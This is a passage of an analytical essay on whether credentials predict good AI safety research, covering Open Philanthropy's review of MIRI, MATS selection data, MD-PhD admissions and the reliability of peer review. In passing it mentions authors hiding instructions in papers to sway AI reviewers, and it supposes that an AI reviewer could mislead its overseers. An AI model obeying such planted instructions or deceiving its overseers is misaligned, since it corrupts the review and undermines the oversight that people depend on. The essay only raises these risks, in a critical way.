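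Karnofsky came to think the second situation was the real one. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks MIRI described, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. By June 2014, his best guess was that people were neglecting a problem they could make progress on.

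Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year, changed Karnofsky's mind more than anything else. He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message very close to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and none that he saw relied on his distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

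Bostrom's position at Oxford may well have helped MIRI's arguments get a hearing that MIRI couldn't get itself, but his book was also more clearly written and came out when interest in deep learning was rising fast. Karnofsky's account isn't enough to separate these effects. MIRI had also contributed to the thinking behind the book. In 2012, Muehlhauser predicted that it would barely scratch the surface of what researchers at MIRI and Bostrom's institute had worked out in conversation.

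Reports from a conference on AI risk in early 2015 convinced Karnofsky that the powerful hidden counterarguments he had imagined didn't exist, though the open letter that followed was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's book. He decided that no field, academic or otherwise, was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about them than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. Successful machine learning researchers often lacked the time or inclination to consider the long term.

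Karnofsky decided to give less weight to missing endorsements and to investigate strange but important ideas more readily, though he still wouldn't bet on an idea he hadn't investigated thoroughly. He had also gained respect for the effective altruism community and planned to give more weight to arguments its members took seriously. Ahmed warns in a study of the field that the community's recruitment and its ideas reinforce each other, which is a reason for caution about replacing one group's opinion with another's in this way.

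His social circle had also changed. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, and he admitted that this and other contacts had influenced him, though he thought only slightly. He also acknowledged that his new views could be as flawed as his old ones. His essay shows that silence can mislead a careful person, but not how often, because funders who are right to ignore an odd proposal have little reason to write about it.

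### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's papers

By 2016, Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of a GiveWell project and was considering a grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy knew of few people who were clearly qualified to judge the research, so it put together its own panel, and it described the procedure when it announced the grant.

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, because the money would pay for more people like them. All five concerned what MIRI called highly reliable agent design. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had the time or computing power to check. For example, a person who has seen many digits of pi might give a far-off digit a one in ten chance of being 5, even though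 that digit is already fixed. Ordinary probability theory doesn't explain how to do this, because it assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, the other paper, concerned software that reasons reliably about software like itself.

Eight outside reviewers and four technical advisors assessed MIRI's work. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. According to an email from Beckstead, they were to judge the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and their significance for the technical problem. The advisors were Paul Christiano of Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Dario Amodei of OpenAI and Chris Olah of Google Brain. They were to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's programme and whether more work of the same kind would reduce the risks from AI. Olah had no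 degree, but Open Philanthropy evidently considered his published work and his colleagues' opinion of him sufficient qualification to help judge an institute that also lacked academic credentials.

Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research, including many conversations with MIRI's staff. He and Christiano already had ties to MIRI. Dewey had been a research associate of the Singularity Institute. Christiano had worked with MIRI, and in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser describes him developing a result from one of its workshops. Their history may have made them more sympathetic, but it also gave them background that the professors lacked. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisors then spent a day comparing their impressions.

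They found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. With the advisors' help, Open Philanthropy estimated that the results as a whole were comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They thought the same student would have been substantially more productive with a supervisor, which agrees with Gleave's view of what a PhD provides. The comparison covered only the submitted work, so it isn't an estimate of everything the institute produced. Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, later counted ten papers on its technical programmes between January 2015 and March 2016.

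The advisors also doubted that the programme mattered much. Some thought solving its problems could help but progress would be difficult. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, and the field has since pursued deep learning.

MIRI's lack of academic standing had therefore misled Karnofsky about whether AI risk deserved attention, but it had misled him less about the technical work. Most of the qualified people who eventually read the papers weren't impressed. The two questions need different judges, because a computer scientist can say whether a proof is hard or new without any special insight into the dangers of future AI.

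### What MIRI had predicted

Beckstead asked Soares to predict the verdicts before the reviewers saw the papers. Soares published his forecasts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). The table compares his forecasts for the outside reviewers of four papers with their actual verdicts. These reviewers received nothing on the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard it presented in person.

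| Paper | Forecast: good / middling / bad | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% / 65% / 25% | Impressive work that few computer scientists could do |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Not an important result |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% / 57% / 35% | Adds little, with gaps in a proof |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed |

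Soares had been right to expect little enthusiasm, although the paper he had given the second-lowest chance of a good review did best. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer found several problems in the proof of the main theorem in *Asymptotic Convergence*, but suspected the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares accepted that it was "a bit lax", and MIRI added clarifications.

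The comments also point to faults that academic training might have prevented, since a supervisor or a coauthor from the field would probably have caught them. One outside reviewer described MIRI's researchers as "smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities", though the reviewer admitted to not having read their papers very carefully. An advisor wondered whether one proof was so complicated because its authors didn't know the relevant literature well. Soares conceded that the notation was more unusual than it needed to be, since the authors "aren't natives to this subfield".

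The reviewers could also be wrong. One asked why the paper didn't use the simplest standard algorithm, which keeps a running score for each source of predictions and gives more weight to the better ones. Soares replied that the paper contained an example built to show that this method fails. Specialists can raise the wrong objection out of habit when a paper uses familiar tools for an unfamiliar purpose.

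Yudkowsky had made a more general argument before the reviews. He expected the most valuable ideas in AI safety to have simple cores, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem. He thought difficult proofs showed that researchers were still confused, and that much of the benefit came from stating a problem clearly enough for others to see that it was open. If he was right, judging papers by their difficulty would penalise the best work. But trivial ideas also look obvious, and his argument doesn't explain how an outsider could tell them from valuable ones.

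Open Philanthropy faced the same difficulty with Soares's forecasts. MIRI expected lukewarm reviews whether or not it had made substantial progress, because reviewers wouldn't have time for the long discussions it thought necessary. If that was true, Open Philanthropy could learn little about MIRI's progress from lukewarm reviews. But a funder who fully accepted this argument could never learn anything unfavourable from outsiders. Open Philanthropy saw no convincing alternative to the review, beyond the conversations it was already having, and gave the results considerable weight.

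In announcing the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" but their criticisms reasonable. It said *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* had led directly to logical induction, a method that combines the advantages of both. The first paper's method respects the logical relations between statements, so incompatible claims never have probabilities that total more than one. The second paper's method learns from patterns, as in the example of pi. MIRI thought it might have explained the importance of these papers badly, or that their importance was hard to see from the papers alone.

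Soares later blamed a misunderstanding. He had meant to warn Open Philanthropy that the papers themselves were weak evidence of MIRI's technical ability, and he was surprised that they counted for so much. A critic found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing than one that included two people with past ties to MIRI and 100 hours of Dewey's time, and said that a group that couldn't make itself understood even then resembled a mystical tradition more than a research group. Soares admitted that a summary Dewey wrote partway through had revealed many misunderstandings between them, and that he should have checked sooner. The episode suggests that reviewers can misunderstand research even when they have time and goodwill, but MIRI was also responsible for explaining its work.

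Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the outside reviews of the three completed papers, along with the advisors' reviews that Open Philanthropy had permission to publish. Readers could assess the comments for themselves but had to trust Open Philanthropy about the reviewers' qualifications, because the reviewers were anonymous.

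### Why MIRI got $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided on $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. It remained unconvinced of the value of the research and said that a case could be made for any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

Open Philanthropy decided to give MIRI some money partly because it was unsure of its own verdict. Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy thought his optimism might reflect a deeper understanding, although his earlier work with MIRI may also explain it. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could do a great deal of good, since MIRI's unusual approach was unlikely to attract much money from traditional sources.

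Open Philanthropy also meant the grant to recognise work that a technical review would not have measured. MIRI had been writing in depth about the value alignment problem since at least 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and had inspired or helped a number of other researchers. Its senior staff had put a lot of time into the review. Open Philanthropy also hoped for better results from MIRI's newer machine learning programme.

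Open Philanthropy weighed this against MIRI's limited contact with universities and the fact that only one person there, a recent recruit, had practical machine learning experience. It also thought that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with MIRI. MIRI's poor standing with academics could therefore harm the whole field even if its papers were good.

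None of these considerations was about degrees, so the case can't show how much a doctorate would have helped. Open Philanthropy expected to offer similar sums to stronger academic grantees, but it made clear that it valued MIRI's research less than theirs and was paying partly for MIRI's other contributions. A fair test would have needed another group, with doctorates and equally odd ideas, to go through the same review.

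### One enthusiastic reviewer

Open Philanthropy had planned a fuller reassessment after two years, but it acted sooner and in 2017 granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The $1.25 million a year was two and a half times the first grant and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy attributed the renewal mainly to one machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction.

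The researcher was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors and by the machine learning community generally. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who met these three conditions as well and was as excited about MIRI's work. This was the kind of endorsement that Karnofsky had asked for in 2011. He had since learned to give less weight to experts' silence, but that gave him no reason to discount their praise. In the earlier example, an endorsement raises the chance that the argument is sound from 50% to 89%, however unlikely the expert was to examine it.

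A funder that consults enough researchers will probably find an enthusiast, though. If one outstanding researcher in ten would praise MIRI's work even if it had no value, a funder that consulted ten of them independently would have a 65% chance of hearing at least one such opinion. Open Philanthropy didn't report how many people it had consulted. In Open Philanthropy's favour, the new reviewer was judging a stronger result than the outside reviewers had seen in 2016.

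Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research because of most of its advisors' opinions, but it was now more confident that the work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It said the review alone wouldn't have justified a comparable grant to just any lab, and that MIRI's history and shared values also mattered. For a philanthropist who expects a few successes to make up for many failures, one excellent judge's enthusiasm may matter more than several others' indifference. Someone deciding whether a safety method is reliable enough to use should give more weight to the sceptics, because even one who finds a flaw could be right.

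By then MIRI had some standing among AI researchers, whatever the reviewers thought of its papers. At a conference at Asilomar in California, Soares sat on a technical safety panel with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and universities, according to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017). MIRI's staff also signed the conference's principles for AI alongside several leading AI researchers. The panel invitation shows that the organisers thought MIRI worth hearing, a much lower standard than the 2016 reviewers applied.

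Open Philanthropy knew that its money would act as a signal. It chose the size of its 2016 grant partly to show how much it valued MIRI without seeming to endorse it fully. A year later, after making more grants in the field, it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. MIRI's critic suspected that, if other donors were holding back, Open Philanthropy's mixed verdict in 2016 was one reason. Those donors would have been relying on Open Philanthropy's opinion much as Karnofsky had once relied on the silence of AI researchers, but Open Philanthropy had examined the work and published its reasons.

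## Whether degrees and other entry signals predict good research

Measuring how often a degree or any other signal points to good research requires comparing what selectors knew about many people at the start with how those people did later. The reviews of MIRI can't show this because they concerned one institute. MATS can make the comparison because it keeps its applications and asks mentors to rate their fellows. The May 2026 review of its selection process, which is also the source of its summer 2026 admission figures, does so.

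### Who wrote the review and what they compared

The review names no author or publisher and appeared on a website separate from MATS's own. MATS staff almost certainly wrote it, because it uses applicants' test scores and mentors' private ratings, calls the selection formula "our composite", and ends with recommendations for the next cohort. A technical note mentions a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so an AI model probably did part of the work. That may be why several written summaries contradict the tables beside them. The tables are more reliable because they come more directly from the data.

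MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers three cohorts, winter 2024–25, summer 2025 and winter 2026, with 55 to 67 fellows in each. Mentors rated each fellow on skill in the subject, ability to carry out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, and MATS averaged these into one rating out of ten.

The researchers tried to predict each fellow's rating from the application, using coding test score, level of education, and the number of skills and topics on the résumé, sorted by depth of experience. For the two later cohorts, they also had reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. Education had only four levels, from no college to a doctorate, so a doctorate in machine learning apparently counted the same as one in an unrelated subject.

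### The coding test

Applicants to these three cohorts took a timed coding test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* uses AUC to measure how well the scores predicted admission. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. If two admitted applicants scored 90 and 60 and three rejected ones scored 70, 50 and 40, the admitted applicant scored higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The AUC is 0.5 for a test that predicts no better than chance and 1 for a perfect test.

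The second column of the table gives the correlation between coding scores and mentors' ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings match exactly, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means that they have no consistent relationship.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

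Coding scores therefore predicted who got in but not who impressed a mentor. The first result is partly circular, because reviewers probably looked at the scores when deciding. The second comes from three groups of 57, 70 and 71 fellows, and the correlation in each could be off by about 0.25 in either direction. Combining all three gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a plausible range of roughly −0.23 to 0.05, so fellows with higher coding scores were probably not rated much higher.

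The review recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. For summer 2026, MATS had already switched to a different coding test, whose scores predicted mentors' choices less well. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports an AUC of 0.61 for the new test among applicants who reached the last stage. Adding the new test's scores to MATS's overall score barely improved its predictions.

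A test of research taste looked more useful. Adding its first part raised the AUC from about 0.62 to 0.68, although the margin of error just included no improvement. This suggests that mentors look for the quality that Gleave and 80,000 Hours consider most important in research leads. The result can't show that the test detects that quality, because mentors had not yet rated that cohort.

### Everything in the application together

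All the features together explained 8% of the variation in ratings in winter 2024–25, 34% in summer 2025 and 26% in winter 2026. The written summary puts the figure below 25% in every cohort, but the table's figures for the last two are higher.

Even these figures are probably too high. The researchers seem to have fitted their model to the same fellows they judged it on, and with so few people a model also fits chance patterns. If the model had five inputs in the first cohort and nine in the other two, as the description suggests, random numbers would have explained about 9%, 14% and 17% respectively, and the first cohort's result is no better than that. The usual correction leaves about 23% for the second cohort and 12% for the third.

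No feature strongly predicted ratings in all three cohorts. Reviewers' scores for research independence seemed to matter in the two cohorts that had them. The written results include no separate figure for education. Education can't have been a strong predictor in all three cohorts, but it could have had a moderate effect that would be hard to detect in such small groups.

Reviewers' scores predicted ratings better than counts of résumé items did. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the four scores reviewers gave each application explained 16% of the variation in ratings in summer 2025 and 18% in winter 2026. Counts of résumé items, which a language model sorted by depth of experience, explained 5% and 6%. The comparison is unfair to the automated method because MATS's current process turns such items into fuller scores, and nobody has applied that process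 to these older applications.

MATS reported that in summer 2026, mentors who study the inner workings of models favoured applicants with mathematics and research skills, while those who work on control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills. If mentors judge their fellows by the same skills, a signal that matters a great deal in one area could look weak across the whole cohort.

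### References and earlier publications

In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, a referee from an AI safety organisation had the strongest link with selection of any type of referee. In summer 2026, at least one mentor or group of mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with such a referee, compared with 7.2% of those without one. For a referee from academic machine learning, the figures were 11.3% and 7.1%. Applicants with a referee from an industry outside AI did worse than those without one, at 4.4% against 9.2%. These figures don't show how much the referee's opinion mattered, because someone who has worked at a safety organisation probably has other advantages too.

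MATS could compare referee types with mentors' ratings only for its winter 2026 cohort. The 32 fellows with a referee from a safety organisation averaged 7.65, against 7.31 for the 54 without one. The 40 with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for the other 46. Judging by the spread of ratings in that cohort, differences of up to about 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so neither result is firm. According to MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, knowing whether a fellow had a referee from a safety organisation also did not improve predictions based on the reviewers' scores.

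The reviewers had scored applicants' motivation to work on AI safety, and a reference from within the field may show much the same thing. Alternatively, mentors may think better of fellows whom a colleague recommended, since mentors and referees in a small field often know each other. The figures fit both explanations, and critics of the field's insularity would expect the second.

Publications are a measure that doesn't depend on mentors' opinions. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses application data to predict whether fellows in four cohorts later published anything, with AUCs from 0.72 to 0.78. In the two cohorts with reviewers' scores, the score for earlier publications contributed most to the predictions.

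Unsurprisingly, people who have published tend to publish again. The AUCs also make the evidence look stronger than it is. One group had only 21 people, few enough for a model with so many inputs to fit well by chance. In another, only about a dozen of the 87 people had published, because the programme had finished recently. For each group, the margin of error runs from little better than chance to very good prediction.

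### Why ratings of admitted fellows hide the value of a signal

Mentors can rate only the few applicants whom MATS admits. Studying only people who passed a selection tends to weaken correlations with the criteria used to select them, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

An example with ten invented applicants shows how it happens. Each applicant has a coding score, and the second row gives the rating that applicant would earn if admitted.

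| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rating | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

Across all ten people, the correlation is 0.87, so the test is excellent. If the programme admits only the four best coders, G to J, the correlation among them is zero. Someone who saw only those four would conclude the test was worthless and might drop it. The next cohort would then include people like A and C.

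MATS's data may contain a real example of this. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that MATS's overall score predicted which applicants mentors would rank with an AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track, but only 0.68 among the 791 who reached the last stage. Part of the drop has a simpler cause, since applicants with low scores usually never reached the mentors.

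Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a five-hour engineering test for some MATS applicants. Among the 87 who completed it, MATS's overall score had a correlation of only 0.05 with the results, compared with 0.15 for the coding test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* notes that all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so the correlation across all applicants would probably be higher.

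Selection can even turn a correlation negative. Suppose a programme accepts people who are either very good coders or very committed to AI safety. A weak coder who gets in must be very committed, while a strong coder may not be. Coding skill and commitment will then be negatively correlated among those admitted, even if they are unrelated among applicants. MATS's fellows fit this pattern, as their coding scores had correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 with mentors' ratings of their commitment to the mission.

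The same problem can hide the value of a degree. In the earlier invented pool of 100 applicants, 12 of the 20 able researchers held PhDs. If a programme tests everyone's work and correctly picks those 20, all of them will do well, and mentors will see no difference between the 12 with PhDs and the eight without. The degree was a good signal of ability among the applicants, but it adds no information once the programme has tested their work.

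The MATS results therefore suggest only that, once MATS has admitted someone, nothing in the application, including their education, strongly predicts how a mentor will rate them. A mentor choosing between two fellows has little reason to prefer the one with more degrees. The results don't show that a doctorate makes no difference to research ability, and they don't apply in the same way to an employer with 2,000 applications, because those applicants haven't yet been screened.

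### How well ratings measure research

Mentors' ratings are also a rough measure of research quality. A mentor who rates a fellow's experiments highly also tends to rate the fellow's commitment and knowledge highly. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that one underlying factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings. Good fellows may be good at everything, but a mentor's general impression probably influences each rating. Mentors also chose these fellows, so some may be reluctant to admit a poor choice.

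Mentors' ratings correlate only weakly with reviewers' grades for fellows' research plans, and the correlation fell from 0.23 in winter 2024–25 to 0.11 and then 0.06. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* also shows almost no correlation between the grades and later publications. If reviewers, mentors and journals each reward something different, a signal that predicts success with one may well not predict success with the others. Anyone claiming that PhDs do or don't produce better research therefore needs to specify who is judging it.

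In the dispute over whether MATS fellows have got worse, MATS replied in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* that mentors' ratings and other measures of ability had "consistently increased". According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the average rating was 7.20 in summer 2024, 7.34 in the next cohort, 7.16 in summer 2025 and 7.52 in winter 2026. This small rise, with one fall along the way, can't settle whether fellows got better, because mentors may expect more as the programme becomes more selective.

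### What alumni think helped them

MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them. Better research or technical skill had the most mentions, with 32. A stronger résumé had 30, professional connections 24, a reference from a mentor 21 and individual support from MATS staff 13. MATS wrote in its summary that connections and the résumé "dominate the list", but skill comes first in its table.

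The summary is closer to the truth if its writers meant to combine the answers that have little to do with learning. The résumé, connections and references together had 75 of the 126 mentions. On that count, alumni credited MATS more often with making their ability visible than with increasing it. An earlier survey of 72 alumni, in 2024, also found both benefits. They said MATS had made them more likely to apply for jobs because it gave them research skills and "legible career capital", meaning evidence of ability that employers recognise.

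A PhD also does both of these things. People find it hard to tell how much they would have learned elsewhere, but they easily remember a new reference or contact. Successful alumni were more likely to answer the 2025 survey, and they may also be the ones whose résumés helped them.

### A larger study of medical researchers

*Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems. It uses data on 4,659 graduates of 80 American MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors to do research and take a little over eight years on average. The researchers fitted their model to 70% of the graduates and tested it on the other 30%, so that chance patterns in the first group would not inflate its measured accuracy.

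The researchers tested whether college grades, medical admissions test scores, years between college and the programme, and personal details such as age, sex and citizenship could predict applicants' outcomes. The outcomes were who would finish within eight years, who would later work somewhere that does research, and who in those workplaces would spend at least half their time on it. They set an AUC of 0.70 as the lowest useful value. None of the applicant metrics, alone or together, predicted these outcomes. Comparing only the top and bottom fifths for grades or test scores didn't help either.

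The data for a smaller set of 593 students from two medical schools included the admissions committee's overall judgement, which took interviews into account. That judgement didn't help to predict which students would leave early, as 70 did. The application data also didn't predict how many papers students would publish from their PhD or how prominent the journals would be. Those papers didn't predict which of the 255 students who had finished their training went on to work in research settings.

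Selectors were more confident than the evidence justified. In another survey, more than 70% of programme directors thought the length of the gap after college definitely or probably predicted who would complete the programme. Brass and colleagues found no sign that the gap's length predicts completion or a later research career. Many applicants now spend the gap in full-time research jobs, presumably because they think it will help them get in. Applicants to MATS who spend weeks practising for coding tests may likewise be working on something that doesn't predict later success.

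The study shares the main limitation of the MATS review, since it included only students who had been admitted. Their grades ranged widely, from 2.09 to 4.00, but those admitted with low grades probably had other strengths, so selection can explain part of the result. All the students were pursuing doctorates, so the study can't show what a doctorate adds. It does show that experienced admissions committees in an established academic field, with far more data than MATS, also struggle to predict which of the applicants they admit will do best.

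Brass and colleagues suspect that the publication results depend more on the student's mentor and project than on anything in the application. The MATS reviewers guessed the same about mentors' ratings, but neither group tested the idea. If they are right, someone entering AI safety should spend less effort on earning another credential and more on finding a good supervisor, whether at a university or in a fellowship.

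Both groups also suggest that scores work better as a minimum standard than as a ranking. Among American medical students, 93% of those with fairly low grades and test scores finish within five years, compared with 97% of those with nearly perfect ones. MATS's reviewers recommend rejecting applicants below roughly the 30th or 40th percentile of those who reach the last stage, because mentors almost never rank the lowest scorers. The medical figures show that people just above a threshold can do the work, but nobody knows how applicants below the MATS cutoff would have performed, because mentors almost never choose them.

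### A better test than counting research leads

The number of research leads with a PhD can't show anyone's odds of becoming a lead with or without the degree, because it leaves out everyone who tried and failed.

MATS could run a better test with the application records it already has, by looking up the later papers of everyone who applied, including the people it rejected. Comparing applicants who had similar publications and research experience when they applied, but different degrees, would show whether a doctorate predicts anything that the rest of the application doesn't. MATS could also compare the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list with those who received offers, because the two groups were probably close in ability. If their later records were much the same, MATS would have reason to think that it mainly identifies good researchers and does less to train them.

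## Peer review and the checking of AI safety research

Test scores, references and degrees are poor guides to which admitted newcomers will do good research, so readers also need ways to check the research itself. Other researchers can assess a paper before publication, criticise it on a forum afterwards, or repeat the work. Repeating it usually means rerunning an experiment, but for a mathematical result it can mean checking the proof by computer.

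| | Who checks | How long it takes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference review | Anonymous researchers and an area chair | 14 to 20 weeks | Errors that only a rerun would reveal |
| Forum review | Any reader who chooses to comment | Hours or days, or never | Faults in posts that few people read, and assumptions that readers share |
| Replication | Another research team | Up to a few hundred hours of work | Flaws in the design of the experiment, which the second team copies |
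| Machine-checked proof | A computer program | Depends on the length, once someone has written the proof as code | A theorem that differs from the paper's claim or rests on false assumptions |

NeurIPS took 20 weeks to reach its decisions in 2026. The alignment track at the conference run by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, closed submissions on 1 August 2025 and announced final acceptances on 8 November, 14 weeks later. Journals can be much slower. In the life sciences, publication can take up to 18 months from submission, according to The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality*. The DeepMind safety team's old rule of thumb for replicating a typical machine learning paper assumes that the second team can use the same model.

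### How often two committees agree

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who happens to review a paper. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 26% of them. The 2021 chairs repeated the test with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about 23%. The conference grew several times over between the two tests, so growth apparently didn't make its decisions more arbitrary.

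These percentages make peer review look more consistent than it is, because both committees reject most of the papers. If two committees each accept 230 of the same 1,000 papers and disagree about 230, then half of the papers each one accepts, 115, were rejected by the other. Two committees that each picked a quarter of the papers at random would disagree about 37.5% of all the papers, so reviewers do much better than chance but are far from consistent.

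Cortes and Lawrence later looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying the best ones.

This matters most to people with short publication records. Someone who submits one good paper with a 50% chance of acceptance will be rejected half the time, whereas someone who submits five such papers has a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. An employer who judges a newcomer by a single acceptance or rejection is therefore relying partly on luck. The experiments also measured only whether two committees agreed, and both can accept a paper that is wrong.

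### Reviews written by AI

Conferences have since begun to test whether AI can review papers. For its 2026 conference, AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation, to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that reached the full review stage. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for alignment research, describe the results in an overview of such experiments. The AI reviews cost less than $1 a paper and took less than a day to produce. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated them above the human reviews on six of nine measures, and the AI did particularly well at finding technical errors.

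Of the reviewers, 46.6% said the AI had caught problems that people would struggle to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed things that people would notice. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. The AI's typical faults were nitpicking, long-windedness and poor judgement of whether a paper was new or important.

In 2025, ICLR used an AI model to improve human reviews. The model checked more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews for vague comments, rude language and objections that the paper had already addressed, and sent private suggestions to the reviewers. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. Judges who didn't know which version was the original preferred the revised one 89% of the time.

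More recent models appear to do better still. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 draft papers that university faculty had submitted to a Harvard feedback service. The service pays expert reviewers well, and 88% of authors who answered a survey rated their reviews as high or very high quality. King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then compared the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample of them. Both GPT-5.5 and the editors preferred the AI reviews, which also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

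AI judges may prefer text that sounds like their own, so King and Worthington also tested human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. They did not measure whether the reviews improved the papers. The service covers a broad range of scholarship, from statistical to purely qualitative studies, so the result may not carry over to machine learning. Other comparisons of human and AI reviews had mixed results. For 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, while two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria.

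An AI review could greatly help an author without a supervisor or colleagues, who would otherwise wait months for detailed criticism. It is harder to rely on AI to decide which safety papers to publish, because some of them study ways to catch models that mislead their overseers, and the AI reviewer could itself be such a model.

### The complaint about speed

Safety researchers who avoid conferences often call them too slow. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect powerful AI within two years may feel they "can't be standing around writing". Adam Gleave said that by the time a conference meets, people have usually seen its big papers on Twitter.

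Gleave's remark also shows why the delay matters less than it seems. Authors can post a preprint as soon as they finish it, and other specialists can use it while it is under review. Only readers who need a conference's acceptance before they take a paper seriously, such as academics outside the field, have to wait. The work of turning results into a conference paper is a more serious drawback, since it takes up researchers' time whether or not anyone is waiting.

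Another complaint is about the quality of reviewing. Reviewing technical papers is hard, unpaid and often compulsory, and some academics now pass the job to ChatGPT. ICML condemned this practice, and also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to win favourable AI reviews. For 2026, it let authors and reviewers choose between a policy that bans AI in reviewing and one that lets reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to make judgements. About 40% of reviewers strongly preferred the ban, and about 30% strongly preferred the other policy.

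A yearly deadline can also leave papers with reviewers who lack the right expertise. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers from a conference on training AI by trial and error, said that assigning all reviewers at once meant choosing them by availability and not necessarily by expertise. Since October it has taken submissions all year, so that an editor who knows the topic can pick the reviewers.

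### Barriers for authors without an institution

Conference reviewers usually don't see authors' names, but a newcomer may have to wait for an account before submitting a paper. Most machine learning conferences take submissions through a website called OpenReview. According to the *Submission instructions* for ALT, a conference on the theory of machine learning, OpenReview activates new accounts automatically for people with an institutional email address, but moderation can take up to two weeks for everyone else. ALT's deadline was 12 October 2026, so an independent researcher who opened an account after 28 September risked missing it. The delay is a small obstacle, but people who have never submitted a paper may not know to allow for it.

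ArXiv's endorsement rule is harder to get around, because newcomers can't get an established author to vouch for them just by planning ahead. Self-taught researchers have the same problem when fellowships ask for references.

### What forums miss

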